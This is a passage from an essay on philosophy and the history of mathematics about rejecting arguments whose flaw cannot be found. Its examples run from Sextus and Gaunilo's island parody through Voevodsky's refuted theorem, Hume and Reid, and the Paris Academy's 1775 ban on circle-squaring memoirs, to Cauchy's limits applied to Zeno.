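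According to Cicero, the Stoics eventually asked their opponents to treat the insoluble cases as exceptions. In Roman civil suits an exception was a clause protecting the defendant, and a defendant who failed to get one from the magistrate could appeal to a tribune. Cicero advised the Stoics to apply to a tribune, since they would never get their exception from him. He also reminded them that Epicurus refused to concede that his friend Hermarchus would either be alive the next day or not. By the logicians' standards, one failure of "either this or not this" would overthrow the whole of dialectic, so the Stoics had little ground to ask for an exception themselves.

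It is uncertain what Chrysippus said about the liar. According to Bobzien, the texts allow two readings. Either he thought that "I am speaking falsely" looks like a proposition but is not one, or he thought that it is a proposition to which bivalence does not apply. She prefers the first reading, on which he may have had the beginnings of a diagnosis. The sentence has the grammar of an ordinary statement, so denying that it expresses a proposition could explain why the argument looked right, whereas exempting it from bivalence only prevents the contradiction. But Chrysippus would have needed some reason for the denial besides the trouble the sentence causes, and if he had one, it has not survived.

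Cicero's comparison is a strong objection to a school that claimed to know which patterns of argument are reliable, but a much weaker one to someone who makes no such claim. She can see that it is light and be sure that no statement is both true and false, so she can accept one conclusion and reject the other before she knows how the two arguments differ.

### Sextus's road to the precipice

Sextus Empiricus turned the Stoics' practice into a general policy. He was a sceptic in the tradition of Pyrrho of Elis and probably lived in the second or third century AD. He ends Book II of his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* with a chapter on sophisms, or deceptive arguments, where he attacks the logicians' claim that people need their science to deal with such arguments.

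Sextus writes that if a road leads to a precipice, we avoid the road because of the precipice rather than throw ourselves over because the road leads there. Likewise, if an argument leads to "some agreed absurdity", we "avoid the argument because of the absurdity", in the translation Bobzien gives, rather than assent to the absurdity because of the argument. He then cites Chrysippus and his followers, who told people to stop partway through the heap argument for fear of falling into absurdity. A Stoic who follows that advice can hardly insist that others find the flaw in an argument before rejecting its conclusion.

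Shortly before this, Sextus compares deceptive arguments to conjuring tricks. He says we know that a conjuror is deceiving us even when we don't know how, and likewise we don't believe plausible but false arguments even when we can't say what is wrong with them. Neither comparison is a solution in Aristotle's sense, but Sextus thought people could do without one.

It is less clear that a sceptic may talk like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) describes his scepticism as a skill of finding, for any argument, an equally convincing opposing argument. Someone with this skill ends up suspending judgement. *The Beliefs of a Pyrrhonist* quotes Sextus's definition of this state as "a standstill of the intellect". But someone who calls a conclusion absurd normally believes it is false, and a person who knows a conjuror is deceiving him has not suspended judgement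 about the trick.

One way to defend Sextus is to read "agreed" as meaning only that the Stoics agree that the conclusion is absurd. Sceptics usually argued from their opponents' premises, as Bobzien notes. His point would then be that the Stoics, given what they believe and how they behave, do not need their own science of sophisms. That is a good argument against the Stoics, and it does not require Sextus to believe anything about heaps. But because it relies on the Stoics' own beliefs and behaviour, it gives no one else a reason to accept or reject the conclusion.

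Sextus may instead have been describing how to live. Thorsrud (2019), in *Sextus Empiricus on the Siren Song of Reason*, argues that the deception Sextus feared from reason was practical. He worried that clever arguments distract people from ordinary life or corrupt it, not about whether they also lead people to assent to falsehoods. This suits the image of the precipice, which travellers avoid because it is dangerous. On this reading, Sextus turns away from the argument and carries on as before, without judging its conclusion.

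Some interpreters think Pyrrhonists gave up only philosophical, scientific and theoretical beliefs, while others think they gave up all beliefs. If Sextus kept his everyday beliefs, he could believe that the 10,000 grains in front of him are a heap, and so reject the conclusion of the sorites. But everyday beliefs have theoretical consequences. Believing that a man has just crossed the room commits him to denying the philosophical claim that nothing moves, on which a Pyrrhonist is supposed to suspend judgement.

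The readings that keep Sextus consistent allow him only to withhold assent, and even that fits his own examples badly. A Pyrrhonist suspends judgement when the considerations on each side are equally convincing, but hardly anyone who looks at 10,000 grains of wheat finds the sorites as convincing as what she sees. The comparison with the precipice works better for a non-sceptic. She can see the drop, so she believes that it is there and concludes that the road is not a safe way home, even though she does not know at which turning she went wrong.

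But she has to see it for herself. Sextus spoke of an agreed absurdity, and people can agree that something is absurd when it is true. Later in his speech, Cicero mentions that some people thought the Stoics were out of their minds for believing that people live on the opposite side of the earth, with their feet towards ours.

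## Parody arguments, from Gaunilo's island (1078) to the present

Sextus's advice to avoid an argument that leads to an agreed absurdity doesn't help when people disagree about whether the conclusion is absurd. A critic can then look for a parody argument, which has the same form and equally plausible premises but a plainly false conclusion. A monk called Gaunilo wrote the best-known parody more than nine hundred years ago against a proof that God exists, although he believed in God himself.

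### Anselm's proof and the Lost Island

Anselm, a monk at Bec and later Archbishop of Canterbury, set out his proof in the *Proslogion* in about 1078. Fordham University's *Anselm on God's Existence* gives the text. He addressed the proof to the fool of the Psalms, who says in his heart that there is no God. The fool has only to understand the phrase "something greater than which cannot be thought". Anselm argued that what the fool understands exists in his thought, just as a picture exists in a painter's thought before he paints it. But if it existed only in thought, one could think of something greater, namely the same thing existing in reality. That contradicts the phrase, so Anselm concluded that it exists in reality too.

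In *Gaunilo's Reply on Behalf of the Fool*, Gaunilo, of the abbey of Marmoutier, described an island said to be richer than any inhabited land. Some call it the Lost Island because nobody can find what does not exist. By the argument he was parodying, the island exists in the understanding because anyone can understand the story. It must also exist in reality, because that is more excellent, and otherwise any real land would surpass it. Gaunilo wrote that if a man tried to convince him in this way, he would think the man was joking or wonder which of them was the greater fool.

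Anselm complained that Gaunilo had misquoted him. Gaunilo wrote of a thing greater than everything else, while Anselm had written of a thing than which nothing greater can be thought. In *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1977), the American philosopher Plantinga agreed that the difference matters, because if there are any islands, it is hardly surprising that one of them is unsurpassed by the rest. But he thought a critic could easily repair the parody by using Anselm's phrase.

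The table follows the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*. G stands for "that than which nothing greater can be thought", and I for "that island than which no greater island can be thought".

| Line | Anselm | Gaunilo, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fool understands the description of G. | The fool understands the description of I. |
| 2 | Whatever someone understands exists in the understanding. | Whatever someone understands exists in the understanding. |
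| 3 | So G exists in the understanding. | So I exists in the understanding. |
| 4 | If G exists in the understanding, one can think of it as existing in reality. | If I exists in the understanding, one can think of it as existing in reality. |
| 5 | G is greater if it exists in reality than if it exists only in the understanding. | I is greater if it exists in reality than if it exists only in the understanding. |
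| 6 | Nobody can think of anything greater than G. | Nobody can think of an island greater than I. |
| 7 | So G exists in reality. | So I exists in reality. |

To get to line 7, suppose that G exists only in the understanding. By line 4, one can think of G as existing in reality, and by line 5, G would then be greater than it is. So one can think of something greater than G, which line 6 rules out. According to the encyclopedia, it is not entirely clear how line 7 follows, since Anselm left so much unexplained, including what it is to exist in the understanding. Any explanation that completes the argument in the left-hand column should also complete the one in the right-hand column.

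### What a parody proves

Nobody believes that the greatest thinkable island exists, so something is wrong with the argument for it, and Gaunilo does not have to say what. If the fault is in the reasoning, Anselm's argument has it too. If the fault is in a premise, Anselm's defender has to find a premise that is more plausible for God than for the island.

Suppose that the reasoning is valid and that someone is certain there is no such island. Her doubts about the premises on the right must then add up to at least 1. If each premise on the left deserves at least as much doubt as its partner, the doubts on the left also add up to at least 1. The argument then can't guarantee a credence in God's existence above 0, so it gives her no reason to believe in God.

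A parody of an argument gives no reason to disbelieve the argument's conclusion. Gaunilo rejected Anselm's proof because the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists, but he wrote that he understood "beyond all doubt" that God exists, and he praised the rest of Anselm's book. A parody does not even establish that the original argument is unsound, because its premise and the original's can be equally plausible when only one of them is true.

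The critic also has to copy everything the original relies on. "Smith is a bachelor, so Smith is unmarried" and "Smith is a baker, so Smith is unmarried" have the same grammatical pattern, but only the first is valid, because of what "bachelor" means, so the second is no objection to it. The encyclopedia therefore matches each parody to one formulation of its target, and a defender who rewords the proof may avoid the objection.

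Critics usually turn to parody when they have no better objection. Showing that an argument is invalid or has a false premise is a stronger objection, as the encyclopedia points out, but often an opponent can do neither. Diogenes could answer Zeno's arguments against motion by walking across a room, but nobody can check Anselm's conclusion that God exists by looking. Gaunilo applied Anselm's reasoning to an island instead, which gave him a conclusion he could judge.

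Gaunilo also tried to say what was wrong with Anselm's argument, though far more people remember the island. He argued that he had only the words in his mind and no idea of the thing they described. He added that a thing has to exist before its greatness can prove anything about it, so Anselm should first have shown that the thing he described exists.

### Why an island might be different

Gaunilo and Anselm, in *In Behalf of the Fool*, appear side by side, and Anselm's reply is confident. If anyone can find anything else that fits his reasoning, he promises, he will find that man his lost island and give it to him, "not to be lost again". He thought that nothing else could fit, for this reason:

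1. One can think of G only as having no beginning.
2. If something does not exist but one can think of it as existing, one can think of it as having a beginning.
3. So if one can think of G as existing, G exists.

Anselm held that one can think of anything with a beginning or parts as not existing. Islands have both, which may be a good reason to think that a new argument based on this principle does not apply to them. But the proof in the table does not mention beginnings, so the island remains an objection to that proof.

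Plantinga argued that the greatest possible island makes no more sense than the greatest possible number, because however many palm trees and dancing girls an island has, another could have twice as many. Nobody can coherently think of such an island as existing, so line 4 fails on the right side of the table. By contrast, he argued, some of the qualities that make a being great do have a maximum. A being that knows whether each proposition is true cannot know more, and power has a maximum too. Plantinga was less sure about love, and admitted that this might be a weak point in Anselm's argument.

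The encyclopedia replies that adding palm trees does not always improve an island, since too many would overcrowd it. The best island would balance many good things, and we can't rule out in advance that some balance is the best possible. Danielyan, who sided with Anselm, reports in *On behalf of St Anselm* that Brian Garrett made a similar case in 2013 by listing the ideal qualities of a perfect island. *Ideally sized islands* replied to Danielyan, Garrett and Plantinga. In 2021 Danielyan was still arguing that Gaunilo's island is incoherent.

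### Demons, lesser gods and test scores

A critic can avoid the objection about palm trees by choosing something that has a maximum if God does. Let D be "that than which nothing worse can be thought", a demon that knows everything, can do anything and always does the most harmful thing. Line 5 becomes the claim that D is worse if it exists in reality. This is at least as plausible as Anselm's version, because an imaginary demon harms nobody, and it leads to the conclusion that D exists. Anselm could not accept that both God and D exist, since two all-powerful beings with opposite aims cannot both achieve them.

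The demon also poses a problem for Anselm's argument about beginnings. Suppose D is by definition a spirit with no beginning and no parts. One can think of D only as having no beginning, so by Anselm's reasoning, D exists if one can think of it as existing. Anselm could reply that evil is merely an absence of good, so the worst thing thinkable would lack everything good, including existence. But the fool has no reason to accept this theory of evil.

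Another kind of parody describes a being as great as possible except for one small defect, such as not knowing the date of a certain battle. If there is a limit to greatness, there is presumably a limit to the greatness of beings with that defect. The same reasoning then proves that such a being exists, and a critic can vary the defect to prove the existence of as many lesser gods as she likes. A defender may doubt whether an almost perfect being with that defect is possible, but he now has to argue each case separately.

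The encyclopedia's own example is the simplest. On a test marked out of 100, the score than which no greater can be thought is 100. If a score exists in reality when somebody gets it, the argument proves that somebody got 100, even if the best score in the class was 83. The obvious reply is to deny line 5, because 100 is no higher a score when somebody has got it than when nobody has. But then the defender has to explain why existing in reality would make G greater when it doesn't make a score higher.

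### Kant's diagnosis

Seven centuries after Gaunilo, Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that existence is not a real predicate, meaning that it adds nothing to the concept of a thing. A hundred real thalers (silver coins) contain no more coins than a hundred possible thalers, though the real ones make a great difference to a man's finances. If this is right, it could explain why line 5 fails. It could also explain why line 5 looked right, because people want the coins to exist and mistake this for a difference between two sums of money.

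Plantinga disputed that Kant's point applies to Anselm. In *The Ontological Argument* (2012), an online reprint of part of his chapter, he explains the point with the word "superbachelor", defined as a bachelor who exists. Necessarily, all superbachelors exist, but it does not follow that there are any. Plantinga agrees with Kant that nobody can define a thing into existence, but says that Anselm never tried to. Anselm did not put existence into the definition of G. Line 5 compares how great G is if it exists with how great it is if it does not, and Plantinga thinks one can make this comparison without treating existence as part of any definition.

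A follower of Kant can answer that the comparison makes no sense, because if G does not exist, there is nothing to be less great. That may be true, but proving it requires a theory of existence, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The encyclopedia lists several rival diagnoses, among them that the concept of God is incoherent, that the argument misuses names and descriptions, and that it assumes its conclusion. According to the encyclopedia, almost all of these need more controversial assumptions than an unbeliever needs to reject the argument. It reports Bertrand Russell's 1946 remark that it is easier to feel convinced that such arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them.

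Many recent defenders have therefore moved to a version that does not use line 5. It relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been:

1. It is possible that God exists.
2. Necessarily, if God exists, then God exists necessarily.
3. Therefore, God exists.

By line 1, God exists in some possible world. By line 2, God's existence is necessary in that world. On the usual logic of possibility, whatever is necessary in one possible world is true in all of them, including the actual one. Kant's dictum does not show which step is wrong. But a parody keeps line 2 and begins with "It is possible that God does not exist". By the same logic, God does not exist and could not exist.

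This parody does not lead to an absurdity, so it cannot show that the original has a false premise, but it does show how little the original establishes. Given line 2 and the usual logic, exactly one of the two possibility premises is true, so a person's credences in them must add up to 1. If she finds them equally plausible, she must give each a credence of 0.5, and God's existence the same. To prefer one premise, she needs some further reason, and that reason, rather than the argument, would support her conclusion. Plantinga claimed only that it is rational to accept line 1 and therefore line 3, but an atheist can say the same of the reversed argument.

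### A theorem refuted without a located error

Each of the two possibility arguments supports denying the other's conclusion. Mathematicians do not expect two proofs to conflict in this way, but Vladimir Voevodsky, a winner of the Fields Medal, faced two that did for fifteen years.

The proofs concern a way of describing shapes by algebra. One records the points of a shape, the paths between its points, the ways of deforming one path into another, the deformations between those, and so on. The algebra is simplest if the rules for combining these items are strict, which means that they hold exactly. In a weak version, the two sides of a rule need only be deformable into each other. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Voevodsky published a proof that strict rules are enough to describe every shape, so long as one may undo a path only up to deformation. (They counted shapes as the same if they differ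 only by a certain kind of stretching and bending.)

Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, argued in 1998 that strict rules cannot fully describe even the surface of a ball. Take two deformations, a and b, that begin and end with the path that stays at a single point. One can combine them side by side, written a · b, or one after the other, written a ∘ b. Strict rules require that

(a · b) ∘ (c · d) = (a ∘ c) · (b ∘ d).

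Let e be the deformation that does nothing, so that combining anything with e leaves it unchanged. Then

a ∘ b = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = a · b, and

a ∘ b = (e · a) ∘ (b · e) = (e ∘ b) · (a ∘ e) = b · a.

So a · b and b · a are exactly equal. On a real sphere they can only be deformed into each other, and how one deforms into the other carries information about the sphere that strict rules discard. Simpson noted that mathematicians had known of this difficulty in principle for some time. His contribution was to show that it makes any reasonable way of turning the algebra back into shapes fail, including the one Kapranov and Voevodsky had used.

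If Simpson was right, Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem was false. He could not say which step of their proof failed, although he suspected the treatment of units such as e. He concluded that either their paper or his own had to contain an error, as *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* recounts.

Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013. He later called the situation outrageous, and thought it had arisen partly because Simpson had not been able to show where the mistake in their paper was.

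How much such a refutation should lower an author's confidence in his own proof depends on how good the critic's proof is. Suppose that, taken separately, he gives his own proof a 95% chance of being correct and the critic's 80%, and treats the two as independent. They cannot both be correct. The chance that only his is correct is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and the chance that they are not both correct is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24, so his confidence in his own proof should fall to 0.19/0.24, or about 79%. If he gives the critic's proof 95% as well, it should fall to about 49%. It stays near 95% only if he gives the critic's proof a very low chance of being correct, such as 10%. He can work out these figures without knowing where the mistake is, and he can find out how good the critic's proof is by checking it.

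Voevodsky rejected Simpson's conclusion because it conflicted with something he trusted, much as Diogenes' onlookers rejected the claim that nothing moves. Unlike the onlookers, who trusted their eyes, he trusted a long proof in which he could easily have made a mistake. *The mathematician and Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky on using automated proof assistants* quotes a March 2014 talk in which he said that he now worked with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, and no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes.

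Other mathematicians also came to accept Simpson's result before anyone had found the error. *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) reported that his paper was largely accepted but that the location of the mistake was still unclear. Voevodsky's own web page, *Publications*, states that his theorem with Kapranov is false and that the error "probably lies in the proof of Lemma 3.4". *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) traced the failure to the diagrams that show how pieces of a shape fit together, which can be much more complicated than Kapranov and Voevodsky had realised.

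*Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020) then traced the error to a single sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4. The sentence asserts that a series of elementary changes always leads from one diagram to another, and the paper gives a counterexample. *Semi-strictification of $(\infty, n)$-categories* (2025) treats both diagnoses as settling where the proof goes wrong. By then nobody needed them to reject the theorem, but they were useful to anyone who wanted to reuse the proof. The 2020 paper showed that the fatal mistake was confined to the second half of the original article. Simpson's refutation could not show this, because it established only that the theorem was false.

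## Proofs against certainties in early modern philosophy and mathematics (1662 to 1882)

Many philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries believed they faced a choice like Voevodsky's, between two conflicting proofs about space. Geometry seemed to prove that a line can be divided forever, while other arguments, some of them Zeno's, seemed to prove that this is impossible. Nobody yet had the theory of limits that mathematicians later used against Zeno, so each side had to decide what to do about arguments it could not fully answer.

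### Port-Royal and Bayle on dividing a line

Arnauld and Nicole, two theologians associated with the abbey of Port-Royal, sided with the geometers. Their *Logic, or the Art of Thinking* appeared in 1662, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic* (2014) ranks it as the most influential logic text from Aristotle to the end of the nineteenth century. One of their proofs that a line has no smallest parts can be spelled out like this:

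1. Suppose that the side of a square consists of m indivisible parts, all of the same size, and its diagonal of n such parts.
2. A square drawn on the diagonal has twice the area of the original square, so n² = 2m².
3. No whole numbers fit this equation. If any did, one could divide out their common factors until at least one of them was odd. But n² is even, so n is even, say 2k. Then m² = 2k², so m is even too.
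4. Therefore, the side and the diagonal do not both consist of a finite number of such parts.

Arnauld and Nicole admitted that they could not understand how matter can be divided endlessly. If it can, the tiniest grain of wheat has as many parts as the whole world, only smaller in proportion. They accepted this because they thought geometry had proved it. They believed that a finite mind should not expect to understand everything about the infinite, and that it has no right to deny something just because it cannot see how it could be true. So they rejected the arguments against infinite division without claiming they could answer all of them.

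Their proof establishes less than they thought. It concerns geometrical lines and does not show that the matter in a grain of wheat has the same structure.

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant scholar living in Rotterdam, gave the opposing arguments much more room in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary*, first published in 1697. Slovaronline's *Bayle's Trilemma* summarises the main argument of his article on Zeno. Anything that takes up space must consist of points without size, atoms that have size but no parts, or parts that can be divided endlessly. Points without size cannot add up to something with size. An atom with size has a left side and a right side, so it has parts. Bayle also rejected endless division and did not think Aristotle's followers could rescue it. If all three theories are false, nothing takes up space, so nothing moves through it.

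Suppose a reader is certain that some things take up space and that exactly one of Bayle's three theories is true. Her credences in the theories must add up to 1, so her credences that they are false must add up to 2. Her confidence in the conclusions of the three refutations must therefore average two-thirds, however convincing each refutation looks on its own.

Bayle let all three refutations stand. According to lecture notes from the University of Western Ontario, he revived Zeno's arguments against motion, which threaten mechanics, and argued that even mathematical truths that seem evident are deeply paradoxical. Critics have traditionally concluded that he wanted to show that all philosophical reasoning is uncertain. McKenna (2017), in *Pierre Bayle historien de la philosophie*, argues that this reading is mistaken and has let critics avoid analysing Bayle's arguments. If Bayle did mean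 to discredit reason, he had a problem, because his three refutations also rely on reasoning about space, and anyone who concludes that such reasoning is unreliable has less cause to trust them.

### Hume on what a demonstration can do

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wished that someone could reconcile philosophy with common sense. On infinite divisibility, he wrote, they had "wag'd most cruel wars with each other", a remark that Jacquette (2000), in *David Hume's Critique of Infinity*, uses as an epigraph. Hume, in *Of the infinite divisibility of space and time*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), tried to end the war by proving that no finite thing is infinitely divisible:

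1. No part of an extended thing is smaller than the smallest idea a person can form of such a part.
2. If one repeats that smallest idea, the total grows with each repetition, and infinitely many repetitions would make something infinitely large.
3. A finite thing that was infinitely divisible would contain infinitely many parts.
4. It would therefore be infinitely large, which is a contradiction.

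Somebody objected to Hume that infinitely many parts need not add up to something infinite if they keep getting smaller. The runner's 100 metres, 50 metres, 25 metres and so on never add up to more than 200. Hume called the distinction between equal and shrinking parts "entirely frivolous", because he thought no part could be smaller than the smallest idea. His whole proof therefore depends on line 1, and few later philosophers have believed that nothing can be smaller than the smallest thing we can imagine.

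Hume expected his opponents to call his arguments difficulties and go on believing in infinite division, much as Arnauld and Nicole had done. He thought this absurd because demonstrations, unlike probable arguments, cannot be weighed against each other. In his view, a demonstration is "either irresistible, or has no manner of force", because nothing can count against a sound one and an unsound one is a mere sophism.

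Hume then used this principle to reject all the mathematicians' objections together, before examining any of them in detail. He argued that whatever the mind clearly conceives is possible, and that he could conceive of something extended that consists of indivisible parts. He concluded that every proof that such a thing is impossible must contain a mistake. Arnauld and Nicole could have used the same principle against Hume, because they thought that their proof about the diagonal was a demonstration, which would make his argument the sophism.

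Hume was right that a real demonstration outweighs all contrary evidence, but a reader only ever has an argument that looks like one, and she can be unsure whether it is. Small doubts about the steps of a long argument can add up to a serious doubt about the whole. Strong evidence against the conclusion should make her less sure still, just as Simpson's proof gave Voevodsky a reason to doubt his own proof.

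Later in the *Treatise*, Hume made much the same point himself. He argued that people can make mistakes when they apply the infallible rules of mathematics, so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". A mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time he goes over it, and grows further when his friends and the learned world approve.

Hume argued that because people's estimates of their own reliability are fallible, and so are their estimates of those estimates, the accumulated doubts should eventually destroy all belief. Yet he observed that someone who can find no error in this argument goes on believing things as before. He attributed this to human nature and did not treat it as evidence that the argument was wrong.

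### Reid's coal pit

Thomas Reid, a Scottish minister and philosopher, treated an unbelievable conclusion as evidence against the argument for it. He had accepted the usual theory that people directly perceive only ideas in their own minds. Liberty Fund's *Scottish School of Common Sense* quotes him admitting that he never thought of questioning such principles until he read Hume's *Treatise*. He thought Hume's scepticism followed from the theory. Unwilling to accept the scepticism, he gave up the theory, for which he could find no solid proof.

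Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), compared philosophers in this situation to a traveller who has taken a wrong turning. While the road looks good, he may go on without suspicion, and others may follow him. But when it ends in a coal pit, he needs no great judgement to know that he has gone wrong, "nor perhaps to find out what misled him". Sextus's traveller only avoids the precipice and draws no such conclusion about the road.

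The last part of Reid's remark was optimistic. In his own case he could doubt one premise, because it was a philosophers' theory with little independent support, but readers of Zeno had no such obvious premise to doubt.

Hume's principle helps Reid here. An argument with a false conclusion is not a demonstration, so by Hume's standard it has no force. Anyone who already knows that the conclusion is false therefore has nothing to weigh against that knowledge, though a person may be wrong in thinking that she knows it.

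Immanuel Kant complained in 1783 that Reid and his allies had missed Hume's point and had appealed to common sense instead of answering him. Sidgwick (1895), in *The Philosophy of Common Sense*, reports Kant's claim that such appeals let "the most vapid babbler" hold his own against a penetrating thinker, but doubts whether Kant had understood Reid. The complaint is unfair because Reid named the premise he rejected and argued against it at length, rather than offering common sense as a diagnosis of the flaw in Hume's argument.

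A more serious problem for Reid is that people disagree about which conclusions are coal pits. Hume thought it absurd that a grain of wheat could have as many parts as the world. Arnauld and Nicole found this just as strange but accepted it. Nobody can see whether a line has smallest parts the way a traveller can see a hole in the ground, so Hume had only his sense of what is conceivable to set against the geometrical proofs. Arnauld and Nicole were right, at least about geometrical lines, which can be divided without end.

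### The Paris Academy stops reading

Philosophers could spend years on a single argument, but the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris had to deal with hundreds, most of them about squaring the circle. Squaring a circle means using only a ruler and compass to construct a square of exactly the same area. A circle of radius 1 has an area of π, so the square must have a side of √π.

On 3 May 1775 the Academy voted to stop accepting or examining memoirs on the problem. As Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, recounts, the occasion was a memoir by a valet of the duc d'Orléans called La Frainaye, who claimed that π is exactly 256/81. The Academy had received more than three hundred such memoirs since 1686. The minutes mention only the circle, but an index by the Académie Royale des Sciences shows that the resolution also covered two other ancient problems, constructing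 a cube with twice the volume of a given cube and dividing any angle into three equal parts. The ban extended to perpetual motion machines as well. The Academy printed four main reasons:

1. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had proved that there is no general solution for an arbitrary sector of a circle, and the same was presumably true of the whole circle.
2. More than seventy years' experience had shown that it was useless to criticise false solutions, because nobody could dissuade their authors.
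3. According to a popular rumour, governments had promised large rewards for a solution, and a public declaration would put a stop to it.
4. The search had been disastrous for several families, so humanity required the Academy to discourage it.

Only the first reason is mathematical, and it leaves a gap, because a problem with no general solution can still have a solution in a particular case. For example, no ruler-and-compass method trisects every angle, but it is easy to trisect a right angle by constructing an angle of 30 degrees.

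Jacob thinks the fourth reason is exaggerated. Of the roughly 150 authors she identified, fewer than ten behaved unreasonably in defending their work. One of them, the Lyon doctor Jacques Mathulon, promised nearly three thousand gold louis to anyone who could prove him wrong. The academician François Nicole (not the Nicole of Port-Royal) proved him wrong in 1727, but Mathulon was not convinced, and a court had to make him pay. His case also illustrates the second reason. The astronomer Bailly warned in 1769 that if the Academy let such authors appeal, it would run out of members before it convinced the authors.

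Nicole could reject many solutions without looking for the mistake. A polygon drawn inside a circle has a shorter perimeter than the circle, and one drawn outside it has a longer perimeter. His tables of polygons therefore placed π between very close limits, and any value outside them was wrong. In 1751 he examined the work of a man named Clerget, who claimed that π is 672416761/214036900, or about 3.14159269. An outer polygon with 24,576 sides showed that π is less than 3.14159268.

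Clerget protested that Nicole had told him all his calculations were correct. They may have been, because his mistake was to assume that two approximations had reached the exact value once they agreed to ten digits. But Nicole's polygon refuted his result whether or not anybody noticed that mistake. La Frainaye was even easier to refute, since 256/81 is about 3.16 and Archimedes had already proved that π is less than 22/7, or about 3.143.

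After 1775 the Academy had even less evidence about a new memoir, and relied on the record of earlier ones. Later writers have put such track-record arguments in terms of probability. Three hundred failures are good evidence that the next attempt will fail too, but much weaker evidence that nobody can square the circle, because many of those who tried did not understand the problem.

The failures of good mathematicians were better evidence that squaring the circle is impossible. As early as 1701, the Academy's published history remarked that geometers would long ago have agreed on this if they could make do with strong likelihoods instead of absolute proofs. They were very confident, but knew that they did not have a proof. Jacob believes that this shared certainty was the deeper reason for the decision of 1775, although the Academy took care not to say so.

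The record justified leaving the memoirs unread, because reading them took a great deal of time, the chance that one was correct was tiny, and good approximations to π were already available. But a person who has not read a memoir cannot say what is wrong with it, and no number of unread memoirs could prove that the circle cannot be squared.

Simon Linguet, a disbarred lawyer turned journalist, complained in 1779 that the Academy was like a synod that refuses to answer questions from its own clergy. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Academy claimed that examining the authors' work was useless, not that ignoring it refuted them. It also did not refuse everything on the subject. In 1777 the academician Jacques Cousin reported on a memoir called "On the impossibility of squaring the circle". Jacob suspects that Cousin's colleagues were hoping for a real proof, but Cousin found only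 a theory about perfectly round, indivisible points.

Johann Heinrich Lambert had taken a first step towards a proof in 1768 by showing that π is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of whole numbers. This was not enough, because the square root of 2 is also irrational, and one can construct it by drawing the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1.

In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that a ruler and compass cannot double a cube or divide every angle into three equal parts. Starting from a length of 1, one can use these tools to add, subtract, multiply, divide and take square roots. Wantzel showed that the simplest equation with whole-number coefficients for any length constructed this way has a degree (highest power) of 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of 2. Doubling a cube requires a length x such that x³ = 2, and dividing a 60-degree angle into three requires a solution of 8x³ − 6x −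 1 = 0. Neither equation can be replaced by one of lower degree, and 3 is not a power of 2, so a ruler and compass cannot construct either length.

Ferdinand Lindemann settled the problem of squaring the circle in 1882 by proving that π is not a solution of any polynomial equation with rational coefficients, whatever its degree. It follows that √π is not one either, so nobody can construct a length of √π with ruler and compass. The academicians had been right about all three problems, but they could not have known this from the solutions people sent them.

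No theorem of this kind rules out perpetual motion machines. Physicists reject them because of the conservation of energy, a law they formulated in the 1840s and have tested in many ways since. Someone who refuses to examine a new design today is therefore still relying on past evidence, though that evidence is far stronger than a series of failed designs.

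## How Zeno's arguments were diagnosed (1821 to the present)

Nineteenth-century mathematicians worked out the theory of limits that earlier readers of Zeno had lacked. Their immediate aim was to repair calculus, the method Newton and Leibniz had invented in the late seventeenth century for dealing with changing quantities.

Suppose that a cart has rolled t² metres after t seconds. To find its speed at that moment, users of the early calculus considered an "infinitesimal" extra time, dt, smaller than any ordinary positive number but not zero. In that time the cart rolls (t + dt)² − t² metres, which is 2t·dt + dt². Dividing by dt gives 2t + dt, and dropping the remaining dt leaves a speed of 2t. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley complained that mathematicians were treating infinitesimals inconsistently. They had to treat dt as nonzero to divide by it, since dividing by zero is the mistake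 in De Morgan's proof that 2 = 1, but then they treated it as zero to drop it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that nobody could adequately explain what an infinitesimal was, but the calculus was extremely useful in physics and mathematicians kept it.

In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy showed how to get the same results without infinitesimals. The cart's speed is the limit that 2t + dt approaches as dt, an ordinary nonzero number, shrinks toward zero. Karl Weierstrass later made the idea of a limit more precise. A sequence has the limit L if, for every margin, however small, all the terms from some point onwards are within that margin of L.

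### Adding up the stages of the race

In Achilles' race against the tortoise, the stages last 10 seconds, 1 second, 0.1 seconds and so on. After n stages he has been running for

100/9 × (1 − 1/10ⁿ) seconds.

After n stages, the running total falls short of 100/9, or 11 1/9, seconds by 100/9 divided by 10ⁿ. Every total from the eighth stage onwards is within a millionth of a second of 11 1/9, and more stages bring the totals within any smaller margin. The limit is therefore 11 1/9. Cauchy defined the sum of an infinite series as the limit of its running totals, so by his definition the stages last 11 1/9 seconds altogether.

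He had to define the sum because nobody can find it by finishing the additions. Thomson (1954), in *Tasks and Super-Tasks*, imagined a machine that adds 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Every number it produces is less than 2, so it never produces the sum, which is 2. The philosopher Watling had argued that each addition brings the total nearer to the limit, so the total must equal the limit after all the additions. Thomson called this circular, because Watling had given "the sum of all the terms" no meaning except the limit.

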